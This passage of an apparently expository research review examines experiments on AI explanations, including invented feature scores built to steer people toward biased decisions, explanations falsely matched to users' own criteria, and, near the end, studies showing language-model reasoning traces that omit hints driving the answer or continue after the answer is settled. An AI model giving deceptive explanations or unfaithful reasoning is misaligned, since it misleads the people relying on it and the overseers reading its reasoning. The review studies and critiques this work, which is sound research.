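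Nearly 1,200 people took part in the main experiments. Each judged 15 cases in one of four tasks, with SHAP, LIME or invented scores as the explanation. The tasks were to decide whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. Everyone who judged a given case saw the same recommendation, so the recommendation can't explain why the groups decided differently. Unlike the random highlights on hotel reviews, the invented scores could push people toward the AI's answer in one case and away from it in the next.

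Li and Yin designed one set of scores to make decisions less fair. In the income task, these scores pushed people to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. In the other tasks, they pushed people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, to find bias in Democratic-leaning texts but not in Republican-leaning ones, and to call texts toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people.

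For each task, the researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' false positive rates and the difference between their false negative rates. In the income task, a false positive is a person who earns 50,000 dollars or less but who a participant predicts earns more. A false negative is the opposite mistake. If participants wrongly predict a higher income for 30 of every 100 men who earn 50,000 dollars or less and 10 of every 100 such women, the difference in false positive rates is 20 percentage points.

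A second set of scores was meant to help users by steering them toward a target decision in each case. That target came from a method that combines people's independent judgments with the AI's recommendation and generally did better than either alone.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI | Scores designed to harm: unfairness compared with SHAP and LIME | Scores designed to help: accuracy compared with SHAP and LIME |
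|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | Greater for false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending | 62% | Greater for false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Biased text | 79% | Greater for false negatives (p < 0.01) | Significantly higher |
| Toxic text | 86% | Possibly greater for false positives (p < 0.1) | No significant difference |

The harmful scores worked, though less consistently than Li and Yin suggest when they write that such explanations can "easily" influence people. Two measures of unfairness in each of four tasks gave eight tests, and three were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. That is more than chance would be likely to produce, since we would expect fewer than one significant result if the scores had no effect. The p-values don't show how large the effects were. The analysis also adjusts for participants' trust in the AI, which the researchers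 appear to have measured after the task, when the scores could already have changed it. Such an adjustment can hide part of an effect or create a false one.

The benefits are also uncertain. Li and Yin compared people who saw the helpful scores with SHAP and LIME groups recruited in an earlier round. Differences between the people recruited in each round could account for some of the improvement, although the analysis adjusts for age, education and several other characteristics. In the toxicity task, people with SHAP or LIME were already right more than 80 percent of the time, which left little room to improve. Nobody worked with the recommendation alone, so we can't tell whether the helpful scores were better than no explanation.

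The invented scores improved decisions because the target decision contained information that the recommendation lacked. When the combined method disagreed with the AI, the search looked for scores that would lead people to reject the recommendation. The scores described the model falsely but gave people a useful hint about whether to believe it. A bank could give its officers the same hint honestly, by telling them that a recommendation is less reliable than usual or by showing them the combined method's result. An experiment could compare this honest version with the invented scores. If both worked equally well, it would be hard to justify inventing scores.

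Both sets contained false content, but attention may also have contributed. A long bar beside "occupation" indicates that occupation counted for a lot and also draws the eye to it. The researchers' neural network includes a term meant to capture redirected attention, but the experiment changed the information and the emphasis together, so it can't separate their effects. A further experiment could do so by telling some participants that the software had made up the scores. They would have no reason to believe the bars, so if their decisions still changed, redirected attention would be the likely cause.

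### Whether anyone noticed

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything wrong with the invented scores. Their evidence comes from a questionnaire answered on a scale from 1 to 5. It asked participants how well the explanations matched their own understanding, how useful, revealing, easy to follow and satisfying the explanations were, and whether they would trust the AI's predictions because of the explanations.

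Participants answered six rating questions in each of four tasks. On only one of these 24 questions did the harmful scores get statistically significantly worse ratings than the real ones. In the toxicity task, people trusted the AI less with the harmful scores than with LIME (p < 0.01). They also found the harmful scores slightly less in line with their own reasoning, but this difference was only marginally significant. The helpful scores did not differ significantly from SHAP or LIME on any question.

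These ratings don't measure how many participants detected the invented scores, because no question asked whether they had noticed anything odd. Each person also saw only one type of explanation, with no other to compare it with. Similar ratings could mean that participants found the invented scores as sensible as the real ones, or that they found both arbitrary. In a study by Chu and colleagues, participants who guessed people's ages rated random saliency maps only a little lower than real ones, which suggests that ratings are not very sensitive to an explanation's quality.

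Participants would also have struggled to catch the invented scores by adding them up. Li and Yin calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the AI's prediction, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Task | SHAP | LIME | Invented to harm | Invented to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Reoffending | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Biased text | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
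| Toxic text | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The harmful scores tracked the AI's predictions less well than SHAP scores but about as well as LIME scores. A careful user who had learned to expect LIME would have had no reason to suspect them. Even an Econ with that expectation would have accepted them, so by the Econ test the harmful explanations were deceptive and not just nudges.

### Explanations that match the user's own criteria

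A designer may also be able to steer people just by finding out what they care about and presenting that as the AI's reason, without predicting how they will respond to each set of scores. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested this in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* with 167 people and three tasks. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to date a person again.

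Participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers estimated from these how much weight each person gave to each feature. In the main part, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The predictions were always the AI's own, but the explanation mixed the AI's weights with the participant's:

displayed weights = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

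The explanation was the original one at α = 0 and described the participant's criteria instead of the AI's at α = 1. Each participant judged 50 cases, ten at each of five levels of α, and didn't know about the adjustment until afterwards.

Suppose the loan software gives income a weight of 0.8 and debt 0.2, while the officer does the reverse. At α = 0.75, the explanation shows 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 for income and 0.65 for debt. The explanation makes it look as if the software relied mainly on debt, as the officer does, when it relied mainly on income.

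In the income task, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher than when they saw the original explanation. The same was true in the dating task, where agreement also rose at α = 0.25. Yang and colleagues don't list 0.5 among the levels that raised agreement, so the effect may not grow steadily. In the reoffending task, agreement didn't change significantly at any level, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it, especially when α was 0.75 or higher. A study that measured only decisions would have missed this effect.

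The stakes may explain why the reoffending task was different. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), another experiment with the same three tasks, notes that people tend to rely too little on AI advice when a task is presented as a high-stakes judicial decision. But explanations can still influence such decisions, because Li and Yin's invented scores made predictions about reoffending less fair. Li and Yin searched for whatever would change the decision, while Yang and colleagues only made the explanation resemble the participant's own thinking. Yang and colleagues also had people commit to an initial decision before they saw the AI's prediction, which may have made them less willing to change it. The two experiments also measured different outcomes. An explanation can make decisions less fair without changing how often people agree with the AI overall, if it increases agreement about one group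 and reduces it about another.

The extra agreement is unlikely to have come from people noticing something they had missed, because an explanation that repeats a person's own criteria directs them to features they were already considering. More probably, people thought the advice was better because it seemed to rest on their own reasons, which they considered good. That can be a fair inference when the system really uses those reasons. An officer who has learned from experience that debt matters has some grounds for trusting a system that gives weight to debt. Here the explanations misstated the system's reasons, so the extra agreement seems to have come mostly from false content, and perhaps partly from people's general liking for views that resemble theirs.

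In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI advisors to ask for advice. When advisors recommended the decision that a participant's values already favoured, also giving the participant's reasons made no detectable difference to that choice (1.9 percentage points, p = 0.54). But participants liked to consult an advisor who recommended the other option for reasons they shared. These results show whom people would ask for advice, not whether they would follow it. Still, a steering system has most to gain when it contradicts the user, which is also when shared reasons seem most attractive.

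Matching explanations to users probably worsens their understanding of the model. If the bank asked the officer in the example what the software would recommend for an applicant with a high income and large debts, the officer would expect a refusal. The software relies mostly on income, so it would probably recommend approval. The officer would therefore struggle to recognise cases where the software's recommendation differs from their own, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

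Yang and colleagues also found that matching the explanations made participants "more uniformly susceptible" to influence. Fukuchi and Yamada plan to adjust the strength of nudges to each user, and they regard differences between users as evidence of freedom. Given this finding, personalisation may effectively remove those differences.

### Defending a discriminatory system

In all these experiments, the person who sees the explanation also makes the decision. Explanations can also go to people affected by a decision, or to auditors checking whether a system is fair, and the system's owner may want them to accept it. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) examines how far someone could use explanations to defend a system that discriminates on purpose. Zhou and Joachims built an explanation system for this task and found that when people can't compare their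 cases, most of them could receive a justification they can verify.

A hypothetical bank deliberately holds women to a stricter standard. It refuses a woman who owes 25,000 dollars and tells her that it refuses applicants with debts above 20,000. It approves a man who owes 30,000 and tells him that it approves applicants who earn more than 70,000, which he does. Each can confirm the facts in their own case, but they would have to compare their cases to discover that the rule she was given would have ruled him out.

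An auditor with access to every explanation may still be unable to catch the bank by looking for contradictions. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* reports that the justifications often contradicted each other once all of them were public. But honest explanations can contradict each other too, because a short rule can't capture everything a complicated model does. The researchers found no intuitive threshold at which the number of contradictions would prove bad faith. They suggest that statistics about the system as a whole may be a better way to check whether its decisions are fair. In the bank example, an auditor could compare how often the bank approves men and women with similar finances.

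This way of defending a decision needs no highlighting, and its statements about the applicant can all be true. It misleads because each letter presents a convenient rule as the reason for the decision. An Econ who saw only her own letter could not tell. Zhou and Joachims showed that such justifications are available, but not how many applicants or auditors would believe them.

In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played a lender who uses an AI system's predictions of who will default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following the recommendation would have brought the most profit. The accurate explanation changed decisions by giving people a fact they cared about, so it was disclosure and not a nudge in Hansen's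 sense.

When participants' bonuses depended on loan repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so participants seem to have been avoiding learning about discrimination more than the explanations themselves. A system owner who removes information about discrimination from the explanations may make lenders more willing to read them.

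## Experiments that measure understanding and attention as well as choice

To find out whether an explanation taught people anything, researchers have to test them again without it. They rarely do this in experiments on steering, but in a few other experiments they test people afterwards, ask them to describe what they know, or track where they look.

### Franklin's test

Franklin's X-ray experiment tests the idea that local explanations resemble nudges and global ones resemble boosts. Doctors work with no AI, with an AI tool alone, or with the tool and one of the two kinds of explanation, and then take a retest unaided two weeks later. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the tool, and comparing the tool-only group with those who also get an explanation shows what the explanation adds. A longer gap makes the retest a better test, because doctors who return too soon may do well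 from memory.

For Franklin, unchanged performance at the retest would indicate a boost. The corresponding pattern for a nudge, which Franklin only implies, is an improvement that disappears with the explanation. These invented figures show how the two patterns might look:

| Group | Correct before | Correct with the tool | Correct two weeks later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 70% | 70% |
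| Tool alone | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Tool and an explanation that works like a nudge | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Tool and an explanation that works like a boost | 70% | 85% | 78% |

Nobody can tell the two explanations apart while the tool is running. At the retest, the last group scores 8 points higher than the doctors who had the tool alone. But its own score has fallen 7 points, so it would fail a strict reading of Franklin's criterion. These doctors lost the tool as well as the explanation, and the tool may detect things that no doctor can learn to see, which is another reason to compare the groups with each other at the retest.

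If a benefit disappears when the explanation is removed, that is evidence against a boost, but calling the explanation a nudge requires further evidence about how it worked. For example, an explanation that reveals an applicant's missed payments improves a loan officer's decision about that applicant but teaches the officer nothing about the next one. Its effect disappears when the explanation is removed, yet it isn't a nudge in Hansen's sense.

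Franklin also suggests asking people factual questions and having them draw a diagram of how they think the system works. These measures help because people can get better at a task without being able to say why, or learn facts about a system that don't help them do it.

### One fact, with and without the answer

The experiments closest to this design retest people in the same session, not weeks later. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used a quiz in which people saw two meals and judged which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. It asked three questions about each of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The first question tested what people already knew, the second sometimes came with help from a simulated AI system, and the third tested whether they could apply the fact to other meals without help.

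For some facts, people answered without AI help and then found out only whether they were right. In earlier research with the same quiz, people learned no more from this feedback than from no feedback. Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50 to 70 percent correct has gained 20 of a possible 50 points, for a score of 0.4.

| Help from the AI system | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards with right-or-wrong feedback only |
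|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, but only after an initial answer (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at once. But when a recommendation came with the explanation, people did not learn significantly more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback, even if they had to commit to an answer first. With the explanation alone they learned much more, and a second sample confirmed this. (The paper gives the size of that sample as 270 in some places and 300 in others.)

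The explanation of a given fact was always the same sentence, so whether it worked like a boost depended on what appeared next to it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who can see the answer don't need to think about the explanation, while people who see only the explanation have to work out which meal it favours.

Attention could also explain part of the result. In the explanation-only version, green arrows pointed to the explanation, while in the other versions they pointed to the recommended answer. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge that the arrows may have made people read the explanation more carefully. Keeping the recommendation on the screen but moving the arrows to the explanation would test this.

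No single experiment compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus a recommendation. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers who wanted to see their own scores, while most in the third were paid workers. This probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because the people in the second experiment were all volunteers. A more serious limitation is that the AI system was always right, so the experiments can't show what people would learn from one that makes mistakes.

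### Explanations that address a likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that people can learn while seeing an AI recommendation if the explanation addresses the mistake they would probably have made. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who enjoys indoor group activities, the AI system recommended pilates.

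A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits for muscles and flexibility, and the indoor group setting. A contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. To produce the contrastive explanation, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's. The software took the exercise that ordinary people were most likely to choose wrongly, compared it with the recommended one on each of the expert's criteria, and kept only the criteria on which the two exercises differed. A language model then turned these differences into sentences.

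The 628 participants judged five cases alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The AI system was right in ten of the 14 cases. The results below adjust for how well people did on the first five.

| Group | Correct with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
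| Contrast with the likely mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

During the 14 cases with help, people did about equally well whether the explanations were one-sided or contrasted the answer with the likely mistake. Afterwards, without help, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher among those who had read the contrasting explanations, a statistically significant difference. An experiment that measured only the cases with help would have missed this difference.

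The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people with AI help who got less than 20 percent of the answers right, but they don't mention applying this rule to people without AI help. Removing the weakest performers only from the AI groups would make AI help look better for learning than it was. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, since the same rule applied to both.

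People learned from the exercise task but learned little from the nutrition quiz when it showed a recommendation. Repetition may explain the difference, because people saw each nutritional fact with AI help only once, whereas the exercise task gave them 14 opportunities to see how the same few criteria work. The nutrition explanations were also contrastive in a sense, since they mentioned only what separated the two meals, but an explicit comparison with a tempting wrong answer may be harder to skip.

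The contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI system was wrong, every group that received help followed its advice more than half the time. The explanation then compared the wrong recommendation with an even worse exercise, which may have made the recommendation look good. People can learn from explanations in general and still be misled by a particular one.

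Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between feeling competent and learning among participants who had AI help. Participants who read one-sided explanations felt significantly more competent than those without AI, but their later scores were not significantly better.

Some people also gained more than others. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from explanations without a recommendation than others did (0.39 against 0.26). Buçinca and colleagues did not find this difference, but in their study, people more willing to consider opposing views scored 52 percent after reading explanations that drew a contrast with the likely mistake, compared with 42 percent for the rest.

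### What remains after the AI system is gone

Neither experiment had a group that saw recommendations without explanations, so it is unclear how much people would have learned from the recommendations alone. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) included such a group. In that study, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, 12 with whatever support their group received, and six more alone.

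The AI system's classifications were always right, but the explanations it gave one group were wrong. These explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but described features of another style. After the classifications, participants explained in writing what characterises each style. A language model scored their answers, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Group (40 people each) | Correct with support | Correct afterwards | Change from before to after, in percentage points | Score for written answers |
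|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI without explanations | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| AI with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| AI with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

Correct explanations seem to have taught people nothing extra about classifying buildings. The group that got them finished 7 points ahead of the group with the AI system alone, but subtracting each group's improvement from its final score shows that it had also started 7 points ahead. Since the AI system was always right, people could learn from its classifications without explanations, as they would from labelled examples in a textbook.

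In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the group given incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than any other group once the AI system was removed. It had also improved almost as much as the other groups that had used AI. These test scores don't support the researchers' summary of their results, which is that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone.

When the support ended, performance fell more in this group than in the group without AI, which the researchers cite as part of their evidence. Most of that fall reflects the loss of an adviser that was always right, because performance fell by similar amounts whatever explanations people had seen: about 23 points after incorrect explanations, 22 after none and 20 after correct ones.

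The written answers are better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly less well than people who had seen only the classifications, though not significantly less well than those with correct explanations or no AI. They could classify buildings about as well as the classification-only group but understood less well why a building belongs to a style, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

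These experiments tested knowledge of the task, whereas Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested knowledge of the model. They asked 335 people to predict the model's output, for example whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. One group trained without explanations. A second saw bars showing how important each feature was, and a third saw bars that also showed which answer each feature favoured. Everyone saw the model's output after each training case, then predicted its output for new cases with and without any explanations they had trained on.

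With the second kind of bar, people could add up the bars for each answer and pick the larger total, so they could do well while the bars were on the screen without knowing how the model treats alcohol or acidity. But people who had trained with either kind of bar tended to do better than the others once the bars were gone, so they had learned something about the model. The strength of this result varied across the three datasets.

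Rawshan and colleagues also estimated how people reasoned by fitting models of different strategies to their answers. Without the bars, 32 to 65 percent of the group that had trained with directions apparently still estimated each feature's influence from memory and added up the results. The others went back to watching a few features that seemed to matter, like people who had never had an explanation. Local explanations can therefore act as boosts for some users and have no lasting effect on how others reason.

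### Local and global explanations of X-rays

Researchers in the United States have run the part of Franklin's design that compares local with global explanations. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to diagnose eight cases from chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The study was split evenly between local explanations, which put boxes around the important parts of the image, and what the researchers called global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition with a statement that the patient's image resembled it.

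When the advice was right, physicians with local explanations made the correct diagnosis in 92.8 percent of cases, compared with 85.3 percent for those with global explanations. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, not a significant difference. Physicians also spent less time considering advice with local explanations and agreed with it more quickly whether or not it was right. They did not rate it as significantly more useful.

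A box might have this effect by drawing the eye, as a nudge would. It also shows a physician which part of the image to check, which could help them confirm a correct diagnosis faster and for good reasons. The two possibilities are hard to separate without a group that saw boxes in random places.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether global explanations act as boosts. A typical X-ray of pneumonia reveals little about how the system behaves across patients, and comparing it with one patient's image is close to explaining a single case. The researchers didn't retest the physicians without AI, so a group that performed worse with the system could still have learned more.

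### Salience without new information

A classic experiment in economics shows how to separate attention from information. In *Salience and Taxation*, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft (2009) worked with a Californian supermarket whose price tags, like most in the United States, left out the sales tax added at the register. For three weeks, they gave about 750 products an extra tag showing the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. A product marked at 5 dollars now also showed the 5.37 dollars that customers had already been paying. Sales of these products fell by about 8 percent compared with other products in the store and with the same products in other stores.

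The result is especially useful because most shoppers the researchers surveyed already knew which products were taxed. The tags therefore changed what people bought mainly by reminding them of a cost they already knew about, which would not have affected a perfectly rational shopper.

Some customers may have mistaken the new tags for a price increase. But the economists also found that beer consumption responded more to taxes included in the shelf price than to taxes added at the till, which this kind of mistake can't explain. Or the tags may have saved people some arithmetic, which would still make them a nudge under Hansen's definition.

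An AI explanation is harder to test this way because it usually adds information about the model. A bank could first tell all its officers that the system relied most on income, and check that they knew both this and the applicant's income. It could then highlight the income for a random half of them. If the highlight still changed decisions, it would have done so without adding information, as the tax tags did.

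Eye-tracking can show directly whether an explanation shifts attention. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave eye-tracking glasses to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom plan shifts at work. Software suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off instead of an early shift, and the participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with short explanations (for example, that the change would reduce overstaffing) and once without.

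| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice and explanations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both shifts in attention were statistically significant, but acceptance and confidence hardly changed. An explanation can therefore change where people look without making them noticeably more likely to take the advice.

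Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan. But the version with explanations also had more text to read next to the advice, which could have reduced the share of time people spent on everything else. A comparison version with equally long sentences that give no reasons would show whether the explanations did more than take time to read.

The acceptance figures also don't measure the quality of the decisions. People could have accepted the same number of suggestions in both versions but chosen better suggestions in one version, and the researchers had no standard for what made a suggestion good. With only 16 participants, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

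### Heatmaps that highlight what already stands out

An explanation that highlights parts of an image may direct people to places they would have looked at anyway. In a well-known earlier case, a heatmap for a model that recognised horses highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers concluded that the model was using the watermark as a clue. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a conclusion is justified.

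The researchers trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each and was useless. The third had no watermarks. The models trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated a dog, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

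If heatmaps show what a model has learned, the watermark should score much higher in the first group than in the second. Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including a version of SHAP for images, and compared the average importance score of the watermark's area with that of the whole picture. Regardless of how the model had been trained, the area typically scored about twice the picture's average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2 or 3 percent.

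The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple filter that finds edges in a picture without using any model. A user who saw the watermark highlighted and concluded that the model relied on it would have been right about the first group of models but wrong about the second.

The experiment shows that users can't safely infer from a bright area in a heatmap that the model has learned to use that area as a clue. The heatmaps may still have been right about what affected the output, because even a useless watermark can influence a model, which may have to compensate for it to recognize the animal underneath. Models trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared (0.87 instead of 0.90), so it evidently affected some of their outputs.

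The experiment had no human participants, and its results apply to images. If they hold for other models, a heatmap may draw users' attention to something conspicuous and give the impression that it was important to the model's output. Users may not notice the problem, since people in the age-guessing experiment rated even random heatmaps only slightly worse than real ones.

### Reading too much into an explanation

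Accurate local explanations can also leave people with false beliefs. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three local explanations: scores for each feature, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the prediction for an applicant would change as one feature changed.

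Participants generally understood what the explanations stated. But when the interviewers asked about something the explanations did not cover, participants often made up a plausible answer without realising the information was missing. Some, for example, treated the shape of a feature's curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

Xuan and colleagues also describe a user who sees that a feature counted against an applicant and infers that increasing it would help. In the loan example, an officer who made this mistake about debt would advise the applicant to borrow more, which could change the recommendation to a refusal.

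Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first points out what the current explanation can't establish and why, and then offers one that answers the question. In an experiment with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising when a conclusion went beyond what the explanation supported. People apparently need to unlearn the wrong reading before more information can help.

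The design of an explanation affects which mistakes people make. Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 20 students who were trying to predict a model's output. When the bars showed only how important each feature was, some students looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the features' values. One guessed the first type of wine whenever acidity (labelled "Vinegar Taint") was more important than alcohol. When the bars also showed which answer each feature favoured, every student who saw them added up the bars. A yellow highlight is like the first kind of bar, because it marks income as important without showing whether it counted for or against the applicant.

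Other students gave up on the explanations. In the later online experiment, between 22 and 35 percent of people who were shown importance bars gave answers that best fit a strategy of ignoring them. An experimenter who found that the bars didn't affect decisions would not know whether people had read them and disagreed or had stopped reading them.

Information about uncertainty caused similar trouble in another part of the hospital study by Rollwagen and colleagues. The software forecast staffing needs and showed a shaded band around each forecast, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. Participants could still identify the days that required action almost perfectly. But most could not reliably pick out the most and least certain days, and the bands lowered participants' confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7.

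### Whether explanations help people and AI work together

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether local explanations help users notice bad advice. The 218 participants read six job applicants' CVs and an AI system's evaluation of each applicant, then gave their own ratings. The system rated three applicants accurately and three 40 percent too low. Half the participants also got explanations. These made little difference when the system's evaluation was accurate, but when it was too low, participants with explanations gave ratings closer to it than those without.

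The participants could see the CVs, so they could have used the explanations to check the evaluations. Hunsicker and colleagues think the explanations instead convinced some people that the evaluations were sound. On this account, people may examine an output less because they feel they understand it better.

A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI system. Whether the system explained its outputs made no significant difference to this shortfall.

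The newer experiments fit this pattern. The AI system that classified buildings was always right, but people who used it were right only about 90 percent of the time. The system that recommended exercises was right in 71 percent of cases, but people who used it were right in fewer than 60 percent. In both experiments, people would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

But comparing joint performance can't show whether people learned. In the exercise task, contrastive explanations would rank slightly below one-sided ones, at 56 percent correct against 58, although they left people better at choosing exercises by themselves. A hospital that expects to have the system every day might reasonably ignore the difference in learning. The difference would matter more to a hospital that relies on its staff to notice the system's mistakes or to work without it when it breaks down.

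## Experiments with written explanations from language models

Many people now get AI explanations as text from an assistant such as ChatGPT. A loan officer who asks one why it recommends approval might read that the applicant's income comfortably covers the repayments and that her employer is hiring. A heatmap or highlight can only mark what is already on the screen, but a written explanation can also include an argument, like the one about the repayments, and new claims, like the one about the employer, which may be made up. The officer may also find the recommendation more convincing just because the explanation is long or sounds certain.

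A text can therefore change a decision by giving people new information or false information, or by its form alone. Only the last of these resembles steering by salience or could be a nudge in Hansen's sense.

### Whether the text describes the model

A language model's written explanation may have no connection to how the model reached its answer, and Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that it can't have one. When asked to explain an answer, a language model predicts one word after another, just as it did when it wrote the answer. To describe its own workings, it would need access to its training data, its parameters or the internal values it calculated along the way, and Sarkar holds that it can't access any of these. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they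 come from outside the process they seem to describe. LIME and SHAP scores, by contrast, are calculated from the model's actual behaviour.

Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as a check, although it came from the same source as the invented cases.

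Sarkar goes too far in calling an accurate self-explanation theoretically impossible. A language model processes its earlier answer again when it writes the explanation, so some information about the original calculation could reach the text. Sarkar also cites a study in which language models' own scores for the importance of each input performed about as well as LIME's. But a reader can't tell an accurate account from one that is only plausible.

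The argument also doesn't cover reasoning traces, which a model writes before its answer. The trace becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the answer, so unlike a later explanation, it can influence that answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on while reaching its answer.

A common test of faithfulness is to put a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests in which language models frequently took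 this shortcut. Models trained to write long reasoning traces may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint.

A trace can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine models to estimate when each had committed to its answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had committed. Someone reading the trace would think these later steps had led to the answer.

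Du and colleagues measured how much individual steps matter. They had small models continue a trace 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the original answer. While solving a geometry problem, one model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which didn't change the probability of its final answer at all. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent. The two sentences look equally important. Language models acting as judges could only partly tell from the text which steps mattered. (A step without a measured effect isn't necessarily idle, because the model might have written something equivalent in its place.)

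Even a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show that the trace validly derives it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) found that models' internal states differ systematically between faithful and unfaithful reasoning. Someone reading only the text can't see these differences, but researchers may eventually be able to use them to warn users about unfaithful traces.

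### Right and wrong answers to exam problems

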